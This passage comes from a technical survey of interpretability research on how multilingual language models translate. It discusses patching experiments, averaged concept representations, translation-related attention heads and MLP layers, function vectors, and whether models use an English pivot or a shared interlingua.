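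The *limone* stage is less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The two kinds of information probably appear in layers closer together in those models, so the clear four-layer gap is partly specific to Llama-2.

### Changing the concept and keeping the language

The first experiment never produced 书. The last position already encodes the output language when the concept reaches it, so a state that carries BOOK also carries Italian. To move BOOK alone, Dumas and colleagues instead copied the state at the last token of *Buch* over the state at the last token of *citron*, at a chosen layer and every layer after it.

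When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave 书 a very high probability. When it began later, the answer went back to 柠檬, because the necessary information from *citron* had already reached the last position.

The patched states come from a German–Italian prompt, so they were computed without any indication that the answer should be in Chinese. Unless the state at *Buch* already contains the word in every language, the model must convert it to 书 at later positions.

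Two explanations remain. The state at *Buch* could represent the concept largely independently of German, in which case the model would need one procedure per output language to turn concepts into words. Or it could represent a specifically German version of the concept, in which case the model would need a separate procedure for each pairing of source and output language. With ten languages, that is 10 procedures in the first case and 90 in the second.

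To choose between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged states. On the first account, each state at the word is roughly a sum:

state = concept + language

Averaging the states for "book" from five different prompts then gives:

average state = concept + average of the five language parts

Averaging leaves the concept intact and blurs only the language part. If each language instead had its own code for "book", the average would mix five different codes, and a procedure built for German or Dutch should work poorly with it.

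The five donor prompts translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Replacing *citron* with the averaged state raised the probability of 书 above the level that a single donor had produced. Averaging five different German–Italian prompts brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages rather than from averaging itself. The gain also appeared in the other models tested, including Llama 3 8B, Aya-23-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

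The averaged state contains more than a cue for the next word. When Dumas and colleagues inserted it into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, Llama-2-7B wrote definitions that were about as close in meaning to the reference definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts.

### What averaging can and can't exclude

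One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the state at 书 itself. This could have helped the model produce that word.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a blend of separate codes would be hard to use. That might not hold if the model had a procedure for each language pair and ran them all at once. Each procedure would receive a fifth of the signal it needs, and the five outputs could add up to a full-strength 书. A shared concept is still the simpler explanation, because the alternative requires the procedures for German, Dutch and Russian to run on a prompt whose examples are all French.

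The averaging experiment counts against a separate store for each language, but it is weaker evidence against an English pivot, because the shared store could still be an English one. If the model turned each foreign word for "book" into an internal equivalent of the English word, the five states would all contain the same thing and their average would work just as well.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test on EuroLLM-1.7B under stricter conditions. They excluded English and both languages of the receiving prompt from the donors, which still left 42 language pairs to average for French to English. They used 398 nouns with human translations, compared with about 100 concepts in earlier work, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, which ruled out false matches from shared first tokens.

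For most language pairs, accuracy with the averaged state was at least as high as in the model's ordinary translation of the same word. The shared representation therefore doesn't depend on having the answer's language among the donors. The separation is cleaner for Russian than for Chinese, however, because the donors for Chinese answers included Cantonese, in which many words are written with the same characters.

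As a control, Körner and colleagues used the state from a prompt that copies an English word as the donor. If the shared store held English words, these donors should have worked at least as well as the average over other languages. They were the best donors for English answers early in training, but for Chinese and Russian answers they were consistently no better than the average, and sometimes worse. This makes a pure English pivot less likely, although English words also have ambiguities that an average over several languages would remove.

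Ambiguous words explain some of the gains. The French *avocat* means both "avocado" and "attorney". EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado", but switched to "attorney" when given the averaged state for the intended concept, since few other languages use one word for both. Averaging also stopped the model from copying the French *tour* unchanged when it should have written "tower". In these cases, the patch clarified the intended meaning rather than improving the translation itself, which may also explain some of the improvement in Llama-2.

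The patch worked less well for rare words, and for the least common concepts it produced more errors than ordinary translation from French and Spanish. Among the outputs that Körner and colleagues checked by hand, partly right answers, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", outnumbered completely wrong ones. An averaged state can evidently specify the general area of meaning without the exact word.

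They also tested 26 checkpoints from EuroLLM's training. The state averaged over languages worked early in training, about as early as the English one. If the model had first built separate stores and merged them later, the averaged state should have lagged behind. Most of these results come from one small model, though shorter tests on OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B were consistent with them.

### Donors that share the instruction but not the content

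When a patch improves an answer, the copied state may have supplied the content or a general signal such as "write English". In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used several kinds of donor to distinguish the two.

The researchers worked with whole sentences. Each prompt contains five example translations and ends with the name of the output language and a colon. For each test, they chose a sentence that the model translates poorly in one direction, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, and well in another, such as Hindi to English. They used the state from the good run (the donor) to replace or adjust the state in the poor run (the receiver). They did this at the final colon, one layer at a time, before the model wrote its first token.

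| Donor | What goes into the receiving run | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the successful run on the same sentence | Content and language |
| Shuffled | The state from a successful run on a different sentence | Language, with the wrong content |
| Mean | The average state over all successful runs, rescaled to normal length | Language and other shared signals |
| Mean difference | The average successful state minus the average poor one, added to the existing state | The same, while the receiver keeps its own content |

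If all four donors have the same effect, their content can't be the cause. If only the matched donor works, the copied state must hold information about that particular sentence.

Qian and Scherrer mainly used Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They first looked at six combinations in which the donor writes English and the receiver should write another language. They scored the output against the English reference translation with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. Between layers 15 and 16, the average improvement jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. It also jumped with the mean and mean-difference donors. At this depth, the state carries a signal for English that doesn't depend on what the sentence says, and the researchers can add this signal as a single direction.

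To isolate content, one test used combinations with the same output language, such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English, so that a patch could improve only the translation and not the language. At layer 16, the matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one was 0.43 points. At layer 17 it was 4.43 points, with the matched donor improving the output by 1.79 and the shuffled donor worsening it by 2.35. The improvement is small, but the damage done by the wrong sentence is good evidence that the state carries content by layer 17.

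Accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test changed at the same layer. With matched donors, it rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while with shuffled donors it stayed near the 25% expected by chance. "Content" is a rather loose term here, since the copied state might hold only the letter of the right answer and nothing of the passage.

When the donor wrote a language other than English, the output language mostly didn't change until layers 22 to 24. Outputs switched to the donor's language more often when the two languages were less alike. With a donor writing Chinese, up to 44% of outputs that should have been in Khmer switched to Chinese. Only 12% switched from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, so the layer 24 figure for closely related languages is based on few outputs.

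Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts from an English default, then adds content, and settles on the target language last. They found the same order in two other 32-layer models. The three stages began at layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B, and at layers 13, 14 and 24 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the switch to English was more gradual.

The patching evidence does not fully support the word "default". All the English donors came from prompts that asked for English, so the early switch shows when that request can be transferred, not that the model would choose English without it. The paper's early group also includes other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and one of its donors wrote German. The logit lens did show English function words rising to 47% at layer 22 when the model was supposed to write Nynorsk, but it was translating an English sentence.

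### Word order as a separate choice

Translating a phrase also requires choosing a word order, because languages order words differently. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that models determine the target word order first, then the language, then the content.

In one test on Llama 3 8B, the receiving prompt gives the English "I saw the green car" and the start of a French translation, "J'ai vu la". French puts this adjective after the noun, so the next word should be *voiture* ("car"). The donor prompt gives "I saw the red chair" and the start of a Dutch translation. Dutch puts the adjective first, so its next word is *rode* ("red"). Copying the donor's state at different layers changed the favoured word in stages:

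| Layer at which the copied property takes over | Favoured word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | *voiture* | Noun first | French | Green car |
| From 14 | *verte* | Adjective first | French | Green car |
| From 17 | *groene* | Adjective first | Dutch | Green car |
| From 19 | *rode* | Adjective first | Dutch | Red chair |

*Verte*, French for "green", matches the receiving prompt in language and content, but Dutch word order would require it next. In this prompt, choosing a word order means choosing which English word to translate first, "green" or "car". The copied state may therefore contain a pointer to part of the source sentence rather than a rule of Dutch grammar.

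The study tested Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT on three constructions: adjectives with nouns, verbs with objects, and modal verbs. For each model and construction, it found the layer where each change was strongest on average. Word order peaked first, then language, then content in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where word order and language both peaked at layer 14.

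The count of eight out of nine overstates the support for a separate word-order stage. Changing only the word order raised the probability of the matching word by at most 0.10. For mGPT the rise was 0.00 in two of the three constructions, so the layer where it peaked in those two means very little. In Llama 3, order and language again changed together on 27 natural sentences, though that sample is too small to settle the matter. The evidence that content comes after language is much stronger, because copying all three properties changed the probability of the donor's word by up to 0.65.

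### Why the reported orders differ

The findings seem to conflict. One study puts language before content, another puts the final language after content, and a third adds a stage before both. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) appear to add another order in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They studied factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, in XGLM-7.5B and EuroLLM-9B. They copied the last-token state from an English prompt into prompts in other languages.

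In the middle layers, patching the model's state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is" often produced *París*. The patch carried over the relation "capital of" but not the language of the first prompt, English. In later layers, the same kind of patch also carried over the language, and the specific answer carried over last. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found in translation.

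The two results are compatible if the relation corresponds to the task rather than the content. Both prompts in a translation experiment ask for a translation, and patching can trace only what differs between them, so Dumas and colleagues couldn't have detected when the task became available. Their "concept" corresponds more closely to the answer to a factual question, which also comes after the language. But the order may depend on the architecture. In mT5, which has a separate encoder for the input, relation and language reached the last position at about the same depth.

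| Study | Model and layers | Prompt | Order at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 32 | Single word | Language (12), concept (16–17) |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B, 32 | Partly translated sentence | Word order (14), language (17), content (19), in the French–Dutch example |
| Fierro and colleagues | EuroLLM-9B, 42 | Factual question | Relation, language, answer |
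| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B, 34 | Whole sentence, not yet begun | English (15–16), content (17), other languages (22–24) |

Gemma's late choice of a non-English language is the only result that still doesn't fit, and much of the discrepancy may come from how the studies measure language. Dumas and colleagues and *Separating Syntax from Language* measure only the next token. Qian and Scherrer judge the language of the complete translation, but they patch only one state, before the first token. The model then generates the rest from a prompt that still names the original language and contains five examples of it. An early patch might therefore make the first word more likely to be Hindi without keeping the rest of the sentence in Hindi.

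The two closely related Llama models fit this explanation. When only the next token is scored, the change of language in Llama 3 8B is strongest at layers 14 to 16 on average, but in Llama-3.1-8B the complete output doesn't change until layer 24. The layer 24 figure comes from pairs of closely related languages, which are the hardest to switch. A direct comparison would require scoring both the first token and the whole sentence for the same patches.

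The orders in the table all describe when information reaches the last token. The concept must be available earlier at the token for *Buch*, because it reaches the last position from there. Whether the model determines meaning or language first therefore depends on which token position is examined.

### The layer where a patch works and the place where knowledge is stored

These results place the output language in layer 12 of Llama-2 and the concept BOOK in layer 16, but they don't show where the model stores this knowledge. In the last-token experiment, layer 16 is where the concept reaches the last token. The weights that link *Buch* to its meaning have already acted at another token position, and probably in earlier layers.

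The word-position experiment doesn't identify those layers either. A patch that begins at layer 0 also covers layers 1 to 31, so its success isn't evidence about layer 0 in particular. The range from 0 to 15 only shows how late a patch can begin and still supply the concept before the last position has finished collecting it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the prompt contains random words instead, restoring that neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", even though the circuit normally needs the head too. To find the earlier steps, they recommend path patching, which changes what one component passes to one other component without changing its other effects.

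Qian and Scherrer express a similar reservation about their own results. They add that when a patch has no effect, the information may still be present at other positions.

Sun and colleagues combine weight patching with activation patching between the same two models to look for a signal's source and follow its route. Two EuroLLM checkpoints could be a suitable pair for studying vocabulary, if one came from before the model learned to translate *Buch* and the other from after.

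## The attention heads and MLP layers that translate a word

Dumas and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at one position, so their experiments don't show which heads brought the concept BOOK to the last token, or which MLP layers turned it into 书. In *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for those heads and layers by changing one component at a time, mainly in Llama-2-7B. That model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

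The paper's patching method changed between an early version and publication. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gives the main figures from the published version.

### Patching one path at a time

Zhang and colleagues used single-word prompts such as `English: "flower" - 中文: "`, where the next token should be 花. They paired each one with a counterfactual prompt that keeps the source word and a similar form but no longer asks for a translation. The early version of the paper lists several kinds. Some remove the target language, as in "Translate 'flower' into Nothing", and others change the verb, as in "How do you eat 'flower' in Chinese?"

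Path patching then measures how much a single component contributes to the difference between the two runs. For an attention head, the early version's procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the ordinary prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the counterfactual run.
3. Hold all other heads at their outputs from the ordinary run, and let the MLPs recompute theirs.
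4. Record the change in the logit of 花 as a share of its original value.

The third step separates path patching from ordinary activation patching. Suppose head A in layer 14 passes information to head B in layer 18, and the logit of 花 is normally 10. Ordinary patching of A also changes B's output, and the logit falls to 4. Path patching holds B fixed, and the logit falls only to 9. Path patching therefore gives A an effect of −10% instead of −60%, because most of A's influence goes through B.

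*The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, describes how a researcher can find A by working backwards. After finding that B affects the output, the researcher patches the paths that lead into B, then the paths into the heads found that way, until the whole circuit is known. The paper also notes that path patching only identifies the important heads. Learning what they do takes other methods, such as projecting their outputs onto the vocabulary.

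Patching paths to the output leaves out a lot of word knowledge by design. Zhang and colleagues patched only the last position because a change at the position of *flower* can't reach it when all the other heads are fixed. The heads that help join *po* and *or* into *poor* act at the end of the word, so this method would give them a score of zero, even though the model might not recognise a split word without them.

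The published version replaces only part of a component's output:

patched output = P a(counterfactual) + (I − P) a(ordinary)

Here a is the component's output in each run, and I leaves a vector unchanged. P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along directions chosen because they consistently distinguish prompts that ask for a translation from prompts that don't. Suppose a head outputs (5, 2) in the ordinary run and (1, 7) in the counterfactual run, and only the first number carries the translation signal. Replacing the whole output gives (1, 7), while replacing only the translation part gives (1, 2), with the second number unchanged.

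This makes the test more specific, but a mixture such as (1, 2) may never occur in normal use, and it can activate a pathway that is inactive on both prompts. The model's output could then change even though replacing the component's whole output would have had no effect.

### A few dozen heads, mostly in the middle layers

Fewer than 5% of the heads were crucial, which is at most 51 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024. According to Papernotes, they are in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. The range from 12 to 20 fits Dumas and colleagues' experiments on the same model, which found that the output language and the concept reach the last token position at those depths.

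Most of these heads help translate more than one pair of languages. The sets for different translation directions overlap by more than 60%, including when one direction is the reverse of the other. Papernotes reports the same pattern for Swahili, Bengali and Arabic.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the crucial heads by where they put their attention:

- Source heads attend to the source word, *flower* in the example.
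- Indicator heads attend to the tokens that signal the task, such as the label 中文 and its colon.
- Positional heads keep track of the order of the tokens.

These names are a more reliable guide to where a head gets its information than to what it copies. For example, an indicator head could pass on "write Chinese", "translate this", or both.

The counterfactual prompts also limit which source heads the experiment can find. When only the target language changes, both prompts are identical up to and including *flower*, so the state at *flower* is the same too. A head that copied the word's meaning regardless of the task would have nearly the same output in both runs, and patching it would have almost no effect. The source heads that the experiment does find must therefore respond to the translation request, for example by attending to *flower* more strongly when the prompt asks for Chinese.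 Finding heads that copy the meaning regardless of the task would require changing the source word and keeping the task the same, as in the *eau*/*fleur* pair.

Zhang and colleagues used mean ablation to check the importance of the crucial heads. As they disabled more of these heads, translation accuracy fell from 90% to below 30%, according to Papernotes, while disabling random heads changed it by less than 2%. Removing many heads together also makes it harder for backup heads to compensate, since some of the backups are probably removed too. But the comparison with random heads may slightly overstate how much the crucial heads matter for translation in particular, because heads in layers 12 to 20 might matter more than average for almost any prompt. A stricter control would draw the random heads from those layers.

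Neither the drop in accuracy nor the counterfactual prompts can separate the meaning from the output language. The counterfactual prompt "Translate 'flower' into Nothing" no longer asks for Chinese, but it also no longer makes sense as a request to preserve the meaning.

### How the MLP layers move towards the target word

The MLPs process what the attention heads have brought to the last position. To track this, the early version compared each MLP layer's input with the embeddings of the source word, the tokens that signal the task and, as a baseline, random English words. In Llama-2-7B, the similarity to the source word and the task tokens rises and then falls, with turning points at layers 13, 18 and 28. The early version also compared the difference between each MLP's output and input with the target word. That similarity is stable at first and then increases, with the same turning points.

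The turning points at layers 13 and 18 are in the range that contains most of the crucial heads, so it seems that heads deliver information about *flower* in the middle layers and that later MLPs use it to build 花. The order was the same in two other models, with turning points at layers 13, 18 and 35 in the 40-layer Llama-2-13B and at 13, 20 and 28 in Mistral-7B.

The similarity to the source word could have fallen even if the model kept the information about that word. The model normalises the residual stream before each MLP, so as other contributions grow, the same amount of source-word information makes up a smaller share of the MLP's input.

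For pairs such as French and Chinese, the early version reports that the MLP updates most resembled English in layers 15 to 24. This comparison measures similarity and doesn't test causation, though Papernotes treats it as causal confirmation of an English pivot.

Similarity to the target word also doesn't show whether an MLP added a new direction or passed on one that an attention head had already supplied. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) separates the two contributions by writing an MLP's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs plus a remainder. In factual recall, the remainder in some deep MLPs moves the state towards the answer token in a task-dependent way. The same decomposition could test whether a middle-layer MLP in Llama-2 turns *flower* into 花 or mostly passes on what the heads supply.

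### Why the last MLP has such a large effect

According to Papernotes, the MLPs that matter for translation begin at about layer 15, and the last MLP accounts for up to 50% of the change in the target token's logit. A layer that stores no translations could account for the same share, so this figure doesn't show that the last MLP stores half of the translation.

Suppose the last MLP doubles the logit of whichever word has the highest logit. On the ordinary prompt, the earlier layers give 花 a logit of 5, and the MLP adds another 5. On the counterfactual prompt, the earlier layers give 花 a logit of 0, so the MLP adds nothing.

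| Run | From earlier layers | From the last MLP | Logit of 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt, last MLP patched | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last MLP doubles the logit of 花, so patching it halves that logit. But the MLP's weights contain nothing that links *flower* to 花, and it would have doubled the logit of another word, such as 水 (water), in the same way.

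There is independent evidence that final layers adjust answers that earlier layers have already found. Geva and colleagues found late GPT-2 neurons that push the leading word down, and *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that the final layer suppresses correct predictions, partly by mixing in frequent tokens. These effects lower the answer's probability, whereas the doubling example raised it, but a layer that lowers the answer whatever it is would also be adjusting confidence rather than retrieving a word.

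A simple test would be to measure the last MLP's effect when the prompt asks the model to repeat 花. If the effect were just as large as on the translation prompt, it couldn't be evidence of a stored translation.

### Training only the crucial heads

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned only the crucial components. Training less than 5% of the parameters improved translation while preserving the model's general abilities, and they take this as evidence that components found with single words also matter for sentences. The early version of the paper gives detailed results for Llama-2-7B. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the scores given here are for the models trained to translate into English.

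| What the researchers trained | German to English (BLEU) | English to German (BLEU) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.8 | 13.0 | 45.9 |
| All 6.7 billion parameters | 35.4 | 27.9 | 42.6 |
| Crucial components, 0.27 billion | 37.1 | 27.6 | 46.0 |
| Random components, 0.27 billion | 32.5 | 22.7 | 45.9 |

Training random components produced 63% of the gain in German-to-English translation and 66% of the gain in English-to-German, so only the remaining third or so can be due to the choice of components. The MMLU score held up equally well whether the components were chosen or random, so keeping most parameters fixed protected the model's general knowledge, regardless of which ones were fixed.

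In another test, the researchers trained heads they had selected for English to Chinese translation and measured translation from English into Czech. BLEU rose from 4.4 to 20.8, compared with 15.8 when they trained random components. This supports the finding that different translation directions share heads, though training random components again produced most of the gain.

The crucial heads are a better place to train than most. As with the editing experiments of Hase and colleagues, however, this is little evidence that the original model stored its translations there.

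### The depth at which examples stop mattering

In an older experiment, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*) studied the depth at which models translate, without looking for individual heads. They gave models a prompt with translation examples followed by a new sentence. They then blocked attention to the prompt's context, but not to the new sentence, from a chosen layer to the end of the network.

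If the mask begins too early, the model cannot learn from the examples that it should translate into, say, French. The mask does little harm if it begins after the states at the new sentence already contain that information. Sia and colleagues report that GPTNeo came close to its normal performance with masking from layer 15, Llama from layer 20 and BLOOM from layer 26.

The Llama figure is close to the end of the range where Zhang and colleagues found most of their crucial heads, which fits the idea that indicator heads have read the task by then. The model can do without the examples from layer 20 on, but it hasn't finished translating at that point, since later layers can still attend to the source sentence and choose words. Because the model generates its answer one token at a time, the layers below the mask can also read the examples again at each new token.

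Sia and colleagues also trained a gate for each attention head that could switch the head off during English–French translation. If a few specialised heads did all the translating, most of the others should be removable. In GPTNeo, the switched-off heads were mostly in later layers, but in BLOOM they were spread across the network. All of these models are now old, and the difference between GPTNeo and BLOOM is a reason not to treat one layer number as typical of transformers.

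### Separate heads for the language and the meaning

Zhang and colleagues' counterfactuals changed the target language and the task together. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two and used whole sentences. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters on translation between English and ten other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Wolof.

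Their prompts contain no instruction. The model sees five example pairs and then a new sentence, and has to infer from the pairs what to do. For translation into French, the three kinds of prompt look like this:

| Prompt | Second half of each example pair | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The correct French translation | Nothing |
| Language corruption | A correct translation, but into Spanish, Japanese, Hindi and so on | The choice of French |
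| Meaning corruption | An unrelated French sentence | The rule that the answer means the same as the source |

The researchers ran a corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over clean prompts, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. A head is a "language head" if this replacement repairs the first corruption and a "translation head" if it repairs the second.

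A sentence has many tokens, so they also had to decide where to make this measurement. They supplied the first i tokens of the correct translation, compared the model's predictions after the clean and the corrupted examples, and chose the position where the two differed most:

i* = the i that maximises KL(prediction after clean examples ‖ prediction after corrupted examples)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The choice of position matters because after a few words of French, a model is likely to continue in French whatever the examples showed. A test at that point could miss the language heads.

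For each corruption, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same across all 20 translation directions. The language heads and translation heads overlapped little, though more than expected by chance. For the top 5% of each, Lasnier and colleagues report a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.13. Since the two sets are the same size, about 23% of these language heads are also translation heads, compared with about 5% for two random sets.

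The patch for the translation heads uses an average over many prompts with different sentences, so most of what is specific to any one sentence cancels out. What remains is more like an instruction to say the same thing in the other language than the meaning of a particular sentence. Other heads have to fetch the content of the source sentence from the prompt.

### Steering and disabling the two groups

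The steering experiment supports this reading. Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a sentence with no examples, no instruction and no mention of a language. As the model generated each new token, they added the average outputs of the chosen heads to the residual stream. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering with about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads produced translations comparable in quality to those the model wrote when told which languages to translate between. The added vectors couldn't have contained the sentence, so the model must have taken the content of its translation from the prompt in its usual way.

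This steering supplied the language signal throughout the answer, with no competing instruction in the prompt, whereas Qian and Scherrer applied a single patch before the first token.

The vectors from the translation heads also worked, with little loss of quality, when the researchers transferred them from one translation direction to another. This suggests that the heads carry a general signal to preserve meaning rather than word pairs such as "flower" and 花.

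For the ablation test, the researchers set the outputs of the top heads to zero and explicitly told the model to translate. This harmed translation significantly more than disabling the same number of random heads. Without the language heads in particular, the model could no longer write in the right target language. The researchers had found these heads using examples without an instruction, while the ablation test used an instruction without examples, so the heads are not just part of a mechanism for copying the pattern of a prompt. This result doesn't show whether they also serve tasks other than translation.

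### What changes between a word and a sentence

In a single-word prompt, a source head has only one word to find, but translating a sentence requires the model to find a different part of the source for each new token. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes heads that do this by mapping source tokens to the corresponding target tokens. These heads make up less than 8% of all heads in the models tested and lie mainly in the middle layers, according to Papernotes. Disabling them damages translation badly, and the models often copy the source text instead.

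The alignment heads also appear stable across languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top-20 sets for different language pairs mostly have a Jaccard index above 0.8, so they share about 18 of their 20 heads. These heads plausibly carry the sentence's content, which the averaged outputs in Lasnier and colleagues' patches can't supply. An alignment head's output depends on the word it is fetching, so averaging over many sentences would erase most of its contribution. Lasnier and colleagues' list of heads could therefore easily omit it.

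The three studies therefore use different criteria when they report that a small share of heads matters. Zhang and colleagues count heads that respond to a translation request. Lasnier and colleagues count heads whose average output restores the target language or the rule about meaning, and Liu and colleagues count heads that match tokens. Their percentages can differ without contradicting each other, and a head could meet all three criteria.

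Sentences also involve word order, which a single-word prompt can't test. *Separating Syntax from Language* replaced the average activations of individual heads with those from another target language. The output distribution generally changed more when the two languages differed more in syntax. English was an exception in Aya Expanse and Llama 3, where the effects of patching to or from English were not proportional to the difference in syntax. So how much patching a given head changes the output can depend on the language pair.

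## Whether translation has components of its own

An attention head that matters for translation may do nothing else, or it may do a more general job that translation also needs. The first possibility fits an account in which the model has a dedicated operation that maps a word such as *fleur* to its equivalent, 花. The second fits an account in which the model processes *fleur* as it would in any French text and expresses the meaning as it would in any Chinese text, so translation needs few components of its own.

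If translation has components of its own, disabling them should impair translation but leave the model's French and Chinese intact. If translation relies on general components instead, disabling those should also impair tasks that involve only one language.

### Function vectors

Some evidence for a dedicated operation comes from vectors that make a model translate a word when nothing in the prompt asks for it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such vectors in more than 40 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities and translation from English to French. Their prompts contain ten solved examples and then one unsolved word. In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, the procedure is:

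1. Run 100 prompts for a task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and 18 tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest values.
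5. Add up the ten heads' average outputs for the task of interest. The sum is that task's function vector.

The vector is an average over many words, so it can't simply contain the right translation. Todd and colleagues tested it on prompts that contain a single word in a question-and-answer layout, with no instruction or examples. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, at layer 9 of 28. This raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Accuracy for English to French reached 44.7%. These figures cover only words that GPT-J gets right when it has ten examples, and an answer counts as correct if its first token matches.

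The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English–French vector it writes *tous les jours*. In another case it also translated the rest of the sentence, so a vector derived from single words also carries a more general signal to write French.

The same ten heads supply the vectors for all the tasks, so only their combined output, which changes with the examples in the prompt, is specific to translation.

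Todd and colleagues argue that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing it. If the vector worked by directly raising the logits of French words, adding it near the end of the network should also work, but its effect there is close to zero. They also built a substitute vector whose 100 most probable tokens under the logit lens matched those of the English–French vector, but it reached only 4.8%. A substitute that matched the whole vocabulary reached 42.0%, but this result is less informative because a vector that matches the probabilities of some 50,000 tokens has to be very similar to the original.

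Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic. For example, a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" comes from this sum:

last capital = copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

The sum reached 60% in GPT-J, compared with 32% for ten worked examples. The corresponding sum for translating the last word into French reached 6%, compared with 45% for worked examples. So, at least in this model, translation into French doesn't behave like a module that combines freely with other operations.

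*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) reports that, in three multilingual models, a function vector extracted from translation from English into one language also promotes correct translations into other languages. Removing the vector harms translation across languages but not performance on general tasks, as one would expect if the vector were specific to translation. The experiments cover only single words.

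Lasnier and colleagues found something similar in the outputs of their two groups of heads. The vectors from the language heads were mostly alike only when the target language was the same. When they projected the translation heads' vectors onto the vocabulary, the top tokens came from many languages and scripts, including Arabic, Korean and Russian, and overlapped between translation directions.

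The original method doesn't work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far in using function vectors to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. Lasnier and colleagues did make Gemma 3 translate by steering it, so the failure may be due to the method rather than to the model lacking such a signal.

### Predicting translation from ability in each language

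An interlingua is a representation of meaning shared by many languages. Earlier researchers deliberately built one into translation systems. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose that large language models develop one without being designed to, and translate by converting the source sentence into it and producing the target sentence from it.

If this is right, translation quality should depend on how well the model handles each of the two languages, and hardly at all on the particular pair. Brinton and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B by fitting:

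BLEU from S to T = β₀ + β_S × ability in S + β_T × ability in T

The table gives R², the share of the variation in BLEU that the equation accounts for, across 18 languages.

| Measure of ability in one language | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text (perplexity per token) | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| Preferring grammatical sentences (accuracy) | 0.294 | 0.235 |
| Preferring grammatical sentences (strength of preference) | 0.324 | 0.233 |
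| Answering multiple-choice questions (GlobalMMLU) | 0.739 | 0.510 |

Brinton and colleagues then added a term that multiplies the two abilities. This term tests whether being good at the source language helps more when the model is also good at the target language. It raised R² by at most 0.0015, which they take as evidence against mechanisms for particular language pairs. But the term isn't specific to any pair, so a special route between, say, Spanish and Portuguese would barely affect it.

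Another of their analyses, better suited to the question, gives each language one score as a source and one as a target. It predicts the BLEU score for a pair by adding the two relevant scores to the overall average. If the average is 20, French as a source adds 2, and German as a target adds 5, the prediction for French to German is 27. If the model had a special route for that pair, the real score would be well above 27. These predictions account for 93% of the variation in Llama's BLEU scores and 88% in Aya's, which leaves at most 7% and 12% for anything specific to a pair.

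Even this result is evidence only against components specific to a language pair. A single translation operation that served all languages equally would raise every score together, so it would affect only the average. The high R² for question answering may instead come from differences in training data. Languages with more training text probably also have more translated text, so a model would get better at both tasks in the same languages.

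The target language matters much more than the source language. The variance in average BLEU is 9.3 times as large across target languages as across source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as large in Aya. Models may be better at reading a language they are weak in than at writing it, although Brinton and colleagues note that BLEU could itself produce this asymmetry because it relies on matching word sequences.

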